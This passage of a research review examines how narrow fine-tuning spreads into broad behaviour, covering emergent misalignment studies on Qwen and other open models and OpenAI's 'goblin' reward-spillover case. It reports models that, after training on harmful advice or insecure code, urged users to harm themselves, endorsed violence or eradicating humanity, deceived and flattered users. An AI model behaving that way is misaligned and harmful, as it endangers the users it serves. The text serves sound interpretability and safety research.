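The fish result fits the strength-and-gate account well. On that account, the safe recipes trained the models to keep the harmful pathway inactive on other food, but there were no safe fish recipes to train them to do the same on fish. A test with only general questions would have missed the remaining problem, which got worse as the share of poisonous recipes rose from 10% to 30%. *Shallow Beliefs* studies a different case, synthetic documents meant to weaken the link between reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and other misconduct. Its result suggests that diluting the documents doesn't reliably remove their side effects.

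Mixing in general data can also improve the trained skill. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) kept the total number of training steps the same but moved some of the general data into the final stage, alongside the target data. The best mix made the target data 1.87 times as efficient for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. Mixing may have made the false facts harder to learn because they contradicted what the models had learned before, whereas these targets were broad skills.

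Mixing general data into fine-tuning does not protect every old ability. *CapTrack* (2026) compared training on legal data alone with training on legal and general data together. The general data reduced forgetting for some models and capabilities but increased it for others, particularly in measures of how models behave and whether they follow required formats.

### Artificial fine-tunes and ordinary training

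The cake-baking model is a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give a known unusual property so they can study it. Ordinary post-training uses much more varied data, so a constant signal for one topic would be less useful.

The lens's developers looked for similar traces in three ordinary chat models by comparing each with its pretrained version. They found no clear difference from the baseline, apart from a few Chinese phrases at one position in a Qwen model, which may have been unrelated to chat training. The traces were almost absent in three models adapted to medical, food or satellite images. Even so, an investigator that used only the activation differences identified more about these models' training than one that could ask them 50 questions.

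The developers conclude that the strong traces are specific to narrow fine-tuning and that model organisms may be poor stand-ins for ordinary post-training. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while still teaching the model the intended behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that how easy model organisms are to interpret depends strongly on the training method.

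The result for chat models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lens works best when a fine-tune has an obvious topic. It might not translate a constant shift towards politeness or caution into recognizable words, and the researchers had to judge relevance without access to the models' training data. Random web text may also be the wrong text to test on. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes activation differences in sentences, reports that the effects of fine-tuning can appear at tokens that refer to the model itself, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which ordinary web pages don't contain.

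## Harmful advice in one field, misconduct in others

Six of the models that researchers examined with the Activation Difference Lens were trained on harmful advice about a single subject, but also gave harmful answers to questions on other subjects. This spread of harmful behaviour beyond the narrow field of the fine-tuning examples is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, only on insecure computer code, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. The model then answered some unrelated questions by telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly, or arguing for the eradication of humanity. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad advice in many fields, and even with data whose individual examples look harmless.

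If interference explains this, fine-tuning has strengthened a pathway for harmful answers, and removing that pathway should bring the model's usual answers back.

### Tracing harmful answers to attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for such a pathway in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on bad advice about extreme sports. The fine-tuning applied LoRA to both the attention heads and the MLP blocks. Each model then gave eight answers to each of 168 questions outside the training topics. The medical model's answers were harmful 26.8% of the time, the financial model's 34.5% and the sports model's 27.3%. An answer counted as harmful if another language model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence.

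Whether an answer is harmful depends on the whole text, so the researchers couldn't trace it to the logit of a single token. Instead they looked for a direction in the residual stream. They took 50 questions, each with a harmful and a harmless answer, ran a fine-tuned model on both answers and averaged its internal vectors over the answer's tokens. The direction for each layer is

v = average over questions of [h(harmful answer) − h(harmless answer)]

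where h is the averaged vector. The direction may also reflect differences in style or content, but adding it to the models' activations at layer 23 did produce more harmful answers. In the sports model, for instance, the number rose from 30 to 48 out of 80.

To find the heads that push towards this direction, Haseeb and Tahir gave the base model and a fine-tuned model the same question. They copied one head's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model at every token of the question, then measured the effect at the last token in layer 23:

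score of a head = cos(h_patched, v) − cos(h_base, v)

A high score means the head by itself moves the base model towards the harmful direction before the model starts its answer. The researchers scored all 368 heads in the earlier layers and kept the top five for each model.

Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five for all three models. Any two of the models also had seven of their top ten heads in common. If each top five were drawn at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be less than one in a thousand.

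However, the models shared more than harmful training data. They started from the same base model and used the same random seed. Their directions also came from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. Some heads may have a strong influence on layer 23 after any fine-tuning. Repeating the search on a model trained on good advice would test this.

### Putting the base model's outputs back

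Haseeb and Tahir then ran a version of the removal test. While each fine-tuned model wrote its answers, they ran the base model on the same text and replaced the outputs of the five selected heads with the base model's. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. The table shows how often the answers were harmful.

| Training topic | No heads replaced | Five selected heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
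|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing the selected heads removed about three quarters of the harmful answers in the finance and sports models. The answers didn't become less coherent, and each model's score on 30 mathematics questions changed by at most one.

This is fairly good evidence of overshadowing in those two models. The replacement affected only five of the 576 attention heads, and all the MLP blocks kept their fine-tuned weights, so most of the machinery for giving acceptable answers must have survived the training.

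As with the Activation Difference Lens, copying values from the base model could also have restored lost information. A second test avoids this problem by setting the heads' outputs to zero. It measured each model's preference for a harmful answer over a harmless one:

preference = average log-probability per token of the harmful answer − the same for the harmless answer

Zeroing the selected heads lowered this preference by 0.066 in the medical model, 0.148 in the finance model and 0.110 in the sports model. Zeroing a set of random heads lowered it by at most 0.017. The selected heads therefore contributed to the preference for harmful answers. Zeroing them in the base model as well would show how much of that contribution came from fine-tuning.

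The medical model still gave harmful answers 22.9% of the time after the replacement. Its five heads seem to account for less of the effect. Copying all five into the base model together covered only about 22% of the distance between the base and medical models along the harmful direction, compared with 48% for finance and 52% for sports. The rest of the medical effect could pass through other heads or the MLP blocks, or it could be damage.

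The results come from nine test questions, with 16 answers to each. In the medical model, replacing the selected heads reduced the rate of harmful answers by 10.6 percentage points more than replacing random heads did, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.7 to 20.2. The nine questions also drew harmful answers more often than the larger set of 168 did, so they aren't typical. All three models are versions of one small model, with a single training run for each topic.

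As in the copying experiments, the replacement doesn't show which weights the training changed, because a head may just pass on a change made in earlier layers.

### Moving heads between models

If each model had built a separate pathway for its own topic, the heads of one model shouldn't work in another. Haseeb and Tahir tested this by copying the outputs of the three shared heads between models. They measured how much of a model's original preference the other model's heads restored:

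recovery = (preference with donor's heads − preference with base heads) / (preference with own heads − preference with base heads)

In the finance model, for example, the preference was 0.013 with its own heads and −0.107 with the base model's. The sports model's heads raised it to 0.004, an average recovery of 0.98, but the medical model's heads raised it only to −0.037, a recovery of 0.59. Across all six pairings, the average recovery ranged from 0.59 to 1.19.

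The fine-tuned heads don't always push the models towards the harmful answer. On one of the nine questions, all three models preferred the harmful answer more strongly with the base model's heads than with their own. Heads from the other fine-tuned models reproduced this reversal, which suggests that the three models' heads carry much the same signal and that its effect depends on the question.

These results come from fixed answers, so they don't show that the heads are interchangeable when a model writes freely. Haseeb and Tahir also didn't test heads from a harmlessly fine-tuned model, which might have restored part of the preference too. They did train a model on good medical advice and replace the same five heads they had selected for the harmful medical model. That model's preference barely changed, from −0.151 to −0.147. The heads' push towards harmful answers therefore seems to come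 from the harmful training data and not just from fine-tuning on medical text.

### Which questions are affected

A model with emergent misalignment still answers many questions normally. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on insecure code and scored its answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). Average scores ranged from 74 to almost 100 across 24 versions of eight questions. Even the format affected the scores. Answers to a bored user's question averaged 83 in the plain version and almost 100 in a version that used JSON, a structured data format.

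Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could predict these differences before any harmful training. They ran the original chat model on each test question, without an answer, and recorded its activations. They measured how strongly each activation pointed along 150 random directions and trained a simple linear model on these measurements to predict the harmlessness score after fine-tuning. The linear model explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores on questions left out of its training. Activations from the pretrained model, before any chat training, predicted the scores about as well.

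The activations could be predictive simply because they contain information about a question's subject, and some subjects give more opportunity for harmful answers than others. In addition, the linear model predicted the final score instead of the change caused by fine-tuning. This makes little difference on the 24 questions, because the original chat model scored at least 97 on all of them. But the predictions were for two larger sets of questions, one designed to test harmfulness, and some of those scores may have been lower before fine-tuning.

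A second analysis comes closer to measuring the gate in the strength-and-gate model. For each training and test question, Zhang and colleagues calculated how fine-tuning had shifted the activation. They expected a test question to shift in a similar way to the training questions if its original activation resembled theirs. To measure the resemblance, they found the 128 directions along which the training questions' original activations varied most. They then calculated what fraction of each test question's activation lay along those directions:

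overlap = length of the part along the training directions / length of the whole activation

The researchers first subtracted the average activation on the training questions from each activation. To measure how similar the shifts were, they reconstructed each test question's shift from the main directions of the training shifts and compared the reconstruction with the actual shift. The table shows the share of the variation in this similarity that the overlap explained, averaged over three combinations of model, training data and test questions. Figures in brackets are for overlap with random directions.

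| Layer | Last token of the question | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (middle) | 84% (3%) | 25% (9%) |
| 64 (final) | 26% (4%) | 18% (1%) |

In the middle of the model, the more a question looked like the training data before fine-tuning, the more similarly it shifted. The relationship was much weaker in the final layer and when the researchers averaged over all the tokens. The last token may be the most informative because the model predicts the start of its answer there.

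The comparison with random directions is a weak control because the main directions of any large set of questions probably capture features that most questions share, such as whether they ask for advice or for a fact. Directions taken from an unrelated set of questions would better show how much similarity to the harmful training data matters. The similarity measure also ignores the size of the shift, so a barely affected question could still count as shifting in the same way.

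One of the two analyses links a question's activations to how harmful the answers become, and the other links overlap to similar internal shifts. Neither directly shows that more overlap leads to more harmful answers. Similarity to the training questions is therefore a plausible condition for emergent misalignment and fits the fish-recipe experiment, but these results don't establish that it is a condition.

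### How well the model learns the harmful task

In most of Zhang and colleagues' runs, harmful answers to general questions increased as the loss on the harmful training data fell. They then trained one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice equally well but stayed more harmless elsewhere, and didn't find one. On 320 test questions, no run scored more than 2.1 points better on harmlessness than any run with a higher training loss.

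This fits the strength-and-gate model, because a learning-rate schedule adds no examples that would make the gate more selective.

However, harmful content may not be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on people's online answers to chemistry questions. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated ones also caused some. Fine-tuning on ordinary text could have damaged the model by weakening its earlier safety training.

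A loss of safety training can't fully explain the pattern of answers, because the model trained on insecure code didn't simply return to its pretrained behaviour. On one version of a question about making money quickly, the pretrained model averaged 96 for harmlessness and the fine-tuned model 74. But on a question from someone fed up with their husband, the pretrained model averaged 68 and the fine-tuned one 94. Across the larger sets of questions, the two models' average scores correlated at only about 0.3.

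### The length of the answers

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues question how robust emergent misalignment is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on the risky advice again. They also tried the opposite order, starting and ending with safe advice. Throughout training, they tested the model on eight harmless general questions.

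The first round of risky advice made the model misaligned, as in earlier studies. The safe advice then seemed to realign it within 40 examples, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again.

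The length difference therefore explains the apparent recovery but not the original misalignment, which appeared before the model had seen any of the safe answers. The experiment doesn't show how longer answers protected the model. Length may have given the network an easy way to separate the two kinds of training, so that it learned to give safe advice in long answers without changing much else. But that doesn't explain why a second round of short, risky answers failed to bring the misalignment back.

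Earlier work had reported that the LoRA weights suddenly change direction when misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues looked for this turn by comparing the weights five steps before and after each point in training. They saw one sharp turn, at about step 200, but it didn't coincide with the rise in harmful answers or recur in later rounds. This shows that a visible change in the weights is a poor guide to when behaviour changes. It doesn't contradict the experiments on attention heads, which changed a model's activations and measured the effect on its answers.

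All these experiments used one model, and most used financial advice. They are a good reason to match the lengths of harmful and harmless training answers, but only a weak reason to doubt that narrow training can cause broad misalignment.

### Harmless controls and lost ability

Fine-tuning might also worsen a model's answers by making it less capable. To separate the two effects, Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE and used it to test eight open models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 datasets. The benchmark has 3,202 items covering eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, false statements and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers left out items on the same subject as the training data.

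They measured each behaviour as a share of the room it had to get worse:

shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and in 80% afterwards, the shift would be 0.5. A shift of 0 means no change, and a negative shift means the model improved.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers. The average shift was 0.233 for the harmful datasets and −0.023 for the controls. The subject of the training questions can't explain that difference, and neither can fine-tuning in itself. The matching doesn't explicitly cover answer length, though, so it may not rule out the problem that Rao and colleagues found.

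The control for the thirteenth dataset, insecure code, used secure code but mostly different questions. In one model, Ministral 3 14B, this control produced a shift of 0.275, while no other control went above 0.090. This result, like the one for the highly rated chemistry answers, suggests that apparently harmless fine-tuning can sometimes have a similar effect.

Domingues and colleagues measured ability with tests of science knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The models trained on harmful data lost an average of 1.4 percentage points, while the controls gained 0.1. The table shows the results for each model, averaged over the harmful datasets.

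| Model | Shift towards harmful behaviour | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Lost ability can't be the main explanation across the models, though it may have contributed to Ministral's high score. Three of the models became more misaligned while improving by 0.6 to 1.3 points on the ability tests, and Gemma 3 4B lost nearly as much ability as Ministral but shifted much less towards misalignment. Even for behaviours such as making false statements, where a less capable model would do worse, changes in ability were only weakly related to the size of the shift.

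The near-zero result for Qwen3.8 27B shows that harmful training data don't always cause emergent misalignment. This model uses ordinary attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, and LoRA didn't change the parts that replace it in the other 48. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this limited the effect of training. Full fine-tuning would show whether the model is resistant or LoRA didn't reach the relevant parts. The second most resistant model, Gemma 4 31B, is also recent, but resistance didn't vary consistently with age or size across the eight models.

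Language models judged all the answers and agreed only moderately with a human annotator. Agreement was particularly low for deception, the behaviour with the largest average shift, so the figures for individual behaviours are less certain than the overall difference between harmful and harmless training. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

### One disposition or several pathways

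Domingues and colleagues describe several competing explanations for emergent misalignment. One is that the base model already contains a general harmful "persona", a set of tendencies it learned from human writing, and that fine-tuning strengthens this persona. Others centre on the intentions implied by the training data or on properties of the training process.

A general disposition to give harmful answers would itself be a pathway and could outcompete the usual one, so this explanation overlaps with that of a pathway that outcompetes others on the wrong input. The two explanations differ in why the pathway is active on unrelated questions. In the worked example, pathway A belongs to one task and leaks onto another. A general disposition would apply to many subjects from the start, so its activity on unrelated questions wouldn't be a leak in the same sense.

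Heads trained on sports advice had almost the same effect in the finance model as its own heads did, which suggests that training strengthens a general disposition. Zhang and colleagues cite a possible reason from earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that learning to be misaligned in every field was more efficient and more stable than learning to be misaligned in only one. Training data that contain only bad medical advice don't penalise the general solution, just as the A-examples in the worked example don't penalise a leak onto B-inputs.

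In the EMERGE results, Domingues and colleagues found that a single component, which raised all eight behaviours together, explained 77.5% of the variation in shifts. This figure may reflect how easily each model changes under fine-tuning more than a shared disposition. They had first subtracted each dataset's average, which left mostly differences between models. Ministral changed a lot on almost every behaviour and Qwen3.8 on none. That difference alone would produce a strong common component, even if each behaviour had its own pathway.

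Other results from the same benchmark suggest that a single disposition isn't enough to explain the changes in behaviour. Pairs of fine-tuned models often had the same rate of harmful answers on the eight questions that most studies use, but 68% of those pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the benchmark's eight behaviours. Training on insecure code or flawed mathematics produced no harmful answers to the standard questions, but the insecure code shifted discrimination by 0.18 and the flawed mathematics shifted deception by 0.31.

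Harmful training probably strengthens a broad pathway that several topics share, along with others that depend on the data. How active the broad pathway becomes also varies with the question. In the finance and sports models, it mostly overrode abilities that were still intact, but damage to those abilities is harder to rule out in the medical results. Replacing the shared heads and measuring all eight EMERGE behaviours would test this explanation, because the behaviours should all decrease together if a single disposition causes them.

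## Goblins in ChatGPT: a rewarded style that spread

Researchers fine-tuned most of the models described so far to study them, but this case comes from ChatGPT, a product in everyday use. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors in answers on unrelated subjects. OpenAI traced much of the habit to a reward that it had applied only in one optional conversation style.

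### The Nerdy personality

OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's use of "goblin" in November 2025, when it checked GPT-5.1 for verbal tics after users complained that the new model was oddly overfamiliar. Use of the word had risen by 175% after the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 estimated that the word "goblin" appeared in over half of their conversations and quoted lines such as "hiding exclusions like little goblins".

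Many of the mentions came from users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Each personality has its own system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before the conversation. The Nerdy prompt asked for an enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses were 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives

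(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as the average response in any other style. A prompt that asks for playfulness could produce some of this difference without any special training. But goblins had also become more common from one model to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the training.

### What the reward favoured

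OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach its models the Nerdy style, with a reward that scored how well an answer fitted that style. To find the cause of the goblins, the company compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with these words.

If the reward had nothing to do with the words, answers containing them would score higher in about half of the datasets by chance. A share of 76.2% therefore suggests a real preference, but the strength of this evidence depends on the number of datasets and the size of the score differences, which OpenAI doesn't give. Answers that mentioned goblins were probably also more playful in other ways, so their tone may have raised the scores rather than the words. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answer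 and scoring it again would settle this.

Either way, the words would have become more common, because reinforcement learning usually raises the probability of every token in a high-scoring answer, including tokens that didn't contribute to the score.

It can do this only for words the model already produces now and then. Ace Linguist (2026), a blog about language, dates the goblins to an earlier model, GPT-4o, from the author's old chats, though some of those may have used GPT-4.5. The author first took the goblins for a deliberate imitation of humour on Tumblr, a social network whose users often call themselves goblins. OpenAI also says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. The reward therefore probably amplified an existing habit.

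### Growth with and without the prompt

The reward explains why goblins became common in Nerdy answers, but OpenAI applied it only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without that prompt. Mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it.

OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to other conversations. The equal proportions also suggest something about the gate, though this is an inference and not a claim that OpenAI makes. Suppose that the rates had been as follows (the numbers are invented):

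| Condition | Rate before | Rate after | Growth factor | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the Nerdy prompt | 0.5% | 2% | 4 | 1.39 |
| Without it | 0.01% | 0.04% | 4 | 1.39 |

The change in log-probability, log(rate after / rate before), is the same in both conditions. The change looks specific to the Nerdy prompt when measured in percentage points, because the rate rises by 1.5 points with that prompt and by 0.03 in the other condition. For a rare word, the change in log-probability is also nearly equal to the change in logit, because the combined probability of all the other words stays close to 1.

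In the strength-and-gate model, training adds (increase in strength) × gate to the logit. If training added the same amount with and without the Nerdy prompt, the gate would have been the same too, so the strengthened pathway would have been about as active without the prompt as with it. The prompt would still have made goblins more likely, as it did before training, but the effect of training would barely have depended on it.

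This outcome is plausible because, without the prompt, a stray goblin in an otherwise good answer may have cost the model nothing.

The figures from actual use are very different. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* uses one of OpenAI's charts to report how much mentions grew for each personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The last two columns are calculated from the first.

| Personality | Growth in mentions | Growth factor | Change in log rate |
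|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 | 3.68 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 | 2.12 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 | 1.29 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 | 0.49 |
| Efficient, Professional | fell | below 1 | negative |

The ratio of mentions between Nerdy and Default became about 24 times as large, so mentions did not grow by the same proportion everywhere. The change in log rate for Default was only 13% of the change for Nerdy, which would mean a fairly selective gate in the strength-and-gate model. The order of the personalities also fits a gate that opens wider on inputs more like the Nerdy prompt, since a prompt for a quirky or friendly assistant probably has more in common with that prompt than one for a professional assistant.

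The two sets of figures may be consistent. The training figures track one model as it is trained, while the production figures compare two finished models that may differ in many other ways. Some other change must have contributed, because the spread of the style rewarded under Nerdy can't explain why mentions fell under Efficient and Professional. People who choose Nerdy may also ask about different things. Mentions can also become more frequent within a conversation. One commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post about the habit, told GPT-5.5 that they liked its goblins and then got them every other turn.

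The equal growth in training is good evidence that the habit spread beyond the prompt. It is much weaker evidence that the prompt had no effect on what the model learned, a claim the production figures make doubtful.

A related technique, inoculation prompting, uses a training prompt to prevent this kind of spread. According to *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, adding a line such as "You are a malicious evil assistant" to the prompts during training significantly reduced the spread of bad behaviour. One likely reason is that the line already makes the behaviour likely, so training has less to change. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language but didn't mention goblins, so the word was probably still rare when training began. That would have left the reward plenty of room to make it more common.

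### Outputs that became training data

OpenAI says the words can also spread when its models' answers from reinforcement learning are reused as examples for later supervised fine-tuning. If the reward has made goblins more common in those answers, fine-tuning on them teaches the model to mention goblins more. The company found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

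A small share of reused Nerdy answers could have a large effect. Suppose that they make up a share s of the examples, that the Nerdy prompt has been removed from them, and that they contain 78 times as many goblins as the other examples. Compared with ordinary answers, the frequency of goblins in the data is then

(1 − s) + 78s

For s = 2.5%, the share of Nerdy responses in ChatGPT, this comes to 2.9. A model that matched its training data would use the word almost three times as often in ordinary conversations. If the examples kept the Nerdy prompt, however, the model could learn to use the word only when the prompt was present, and any wider spread would again depend on a leak. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reused examples kept their prompts.

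Training a model on its own answers makes "goblin" more common only if something keeps increasing the word's use, such as a reward that favours it or a process that selects playful answers as good examples. A model trained on a random sample of its answers should go on using the word about as often as before.

Only one of the two causes necessarily involves interference. If a reward under one prompt changes answers under another, the behaviour has spread to inputs outside the training task. If ordinary-looking training examples contain goblins, the model has learned to mention goblins from those examples, and the behaviour need not have spread from one kind of input to another during that round of training.

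Production figures can't separate the two causes, because both make goblins more common outside the Nerdy personality and both can add to the increase with each new model. The order of the personalities also fits both, since a model that learns from playful answers with goblins in them could learn to use goblins mainly when it is being playful.

The figures from during training are more informative. If OpenAI tracked a stretch of reinforcement learning that included no fine-tuning on reused answers, the loop couldn't have caused the rise within that stretch. The company doesn't say whether it did. A direct test would train four copies of the same model, one with the Nerdy reward, one with the reused examples that contain creature words, one with both, and one with neither. If the copy with only the reward mentioned goblins in ordinary answers, they would have to come from a leak.

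*The goblins are the paperclips*, a forum essay from May 2026, treats the episode as strong evidence that the effects of rewards spread from one condition to another. Its title refers to a thought experiment in which an AI system pursues paperclip production far beyond what its makers intended. The essay attributes the goblins to both shared parameters and reused outputs, but it offers no new data to show how much each contributed. Its better point is that OpenAI could find this side effect by searching for a single noun, whereas a change in how a model formats its answers or how confident it sounds would be harder to notice.

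### What outsiders could check

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models, found a similar rise in creature words across OpenAI's models in its own traffic. This supports the claim that the habit existed, but outsiders haven't verified OpenAI's explanation. The figures on the reward and on mentions during training all come from the company.

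The forum post also describes a direct attempt to get several models to mention goblins by asking each question ten times. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, while GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times. GPT-5.5 also never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure.

The author first took these results as evidence that the habit was not a side effect of training on feedback, but accepted OpenAI's explanation when it appeared. The tests probably missed the habit because they asked for a single word, which leaves no room for a metaphor, and OpenAI reports that the goblins appeared in metaphors. If the same pathway caused the habit throughout, its activity must have depended on the kind of text the model was writing, even if it depended little on the Nerdy prompt.

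No one has published circuit measurements for this case. OpenAI's account contains no activation patching or ablation, and outside researchers can't run these experiments without the models' weights. The claim that training strengthened a pathway is therefore an inference from how often certain words appear.

There is also no evidence that the models got worse at any task. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with faults that show up as a falling test score, and an answer that mentions a goblin can still be correct. The case is therefore an example of spillover, but not clearly of overshadowing or damage. At most, the goblins displaced other wording. For a removal test, researchers would have to subtract whatever the Nerdy reward strengthened and check whether the earlier wording came back.

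### The fixes and GPT-5.5

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became much less common in GPT-5.4's answers. Most of that drop can be explained without any change to the model. If the Nerdy users had switched to other styles and seen goblins mentioned at the average rate for those styles, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%.

For later training, the company removed the reward that favoured the words and filtered out training data that contained them. It had also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

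These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. Some users noticed the habit in software work, including one quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* who found it "hilarious" that the model couldn't stop calling bugs "gremlins" and "goblins".

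OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. PC Gamer calls this a "band aid solution". That is fair for GPT-5.5, because the instruction doesn't change the model's weights and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it. For later models, the changes to the reward and the training data do address the likely causes.

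OpenAI made both changes together, so a decline in goblins in later models wouldn't show which cause mattered more. Its account ends with GPT-5.5, and there don't seem to be any published figures on goblins for later models.
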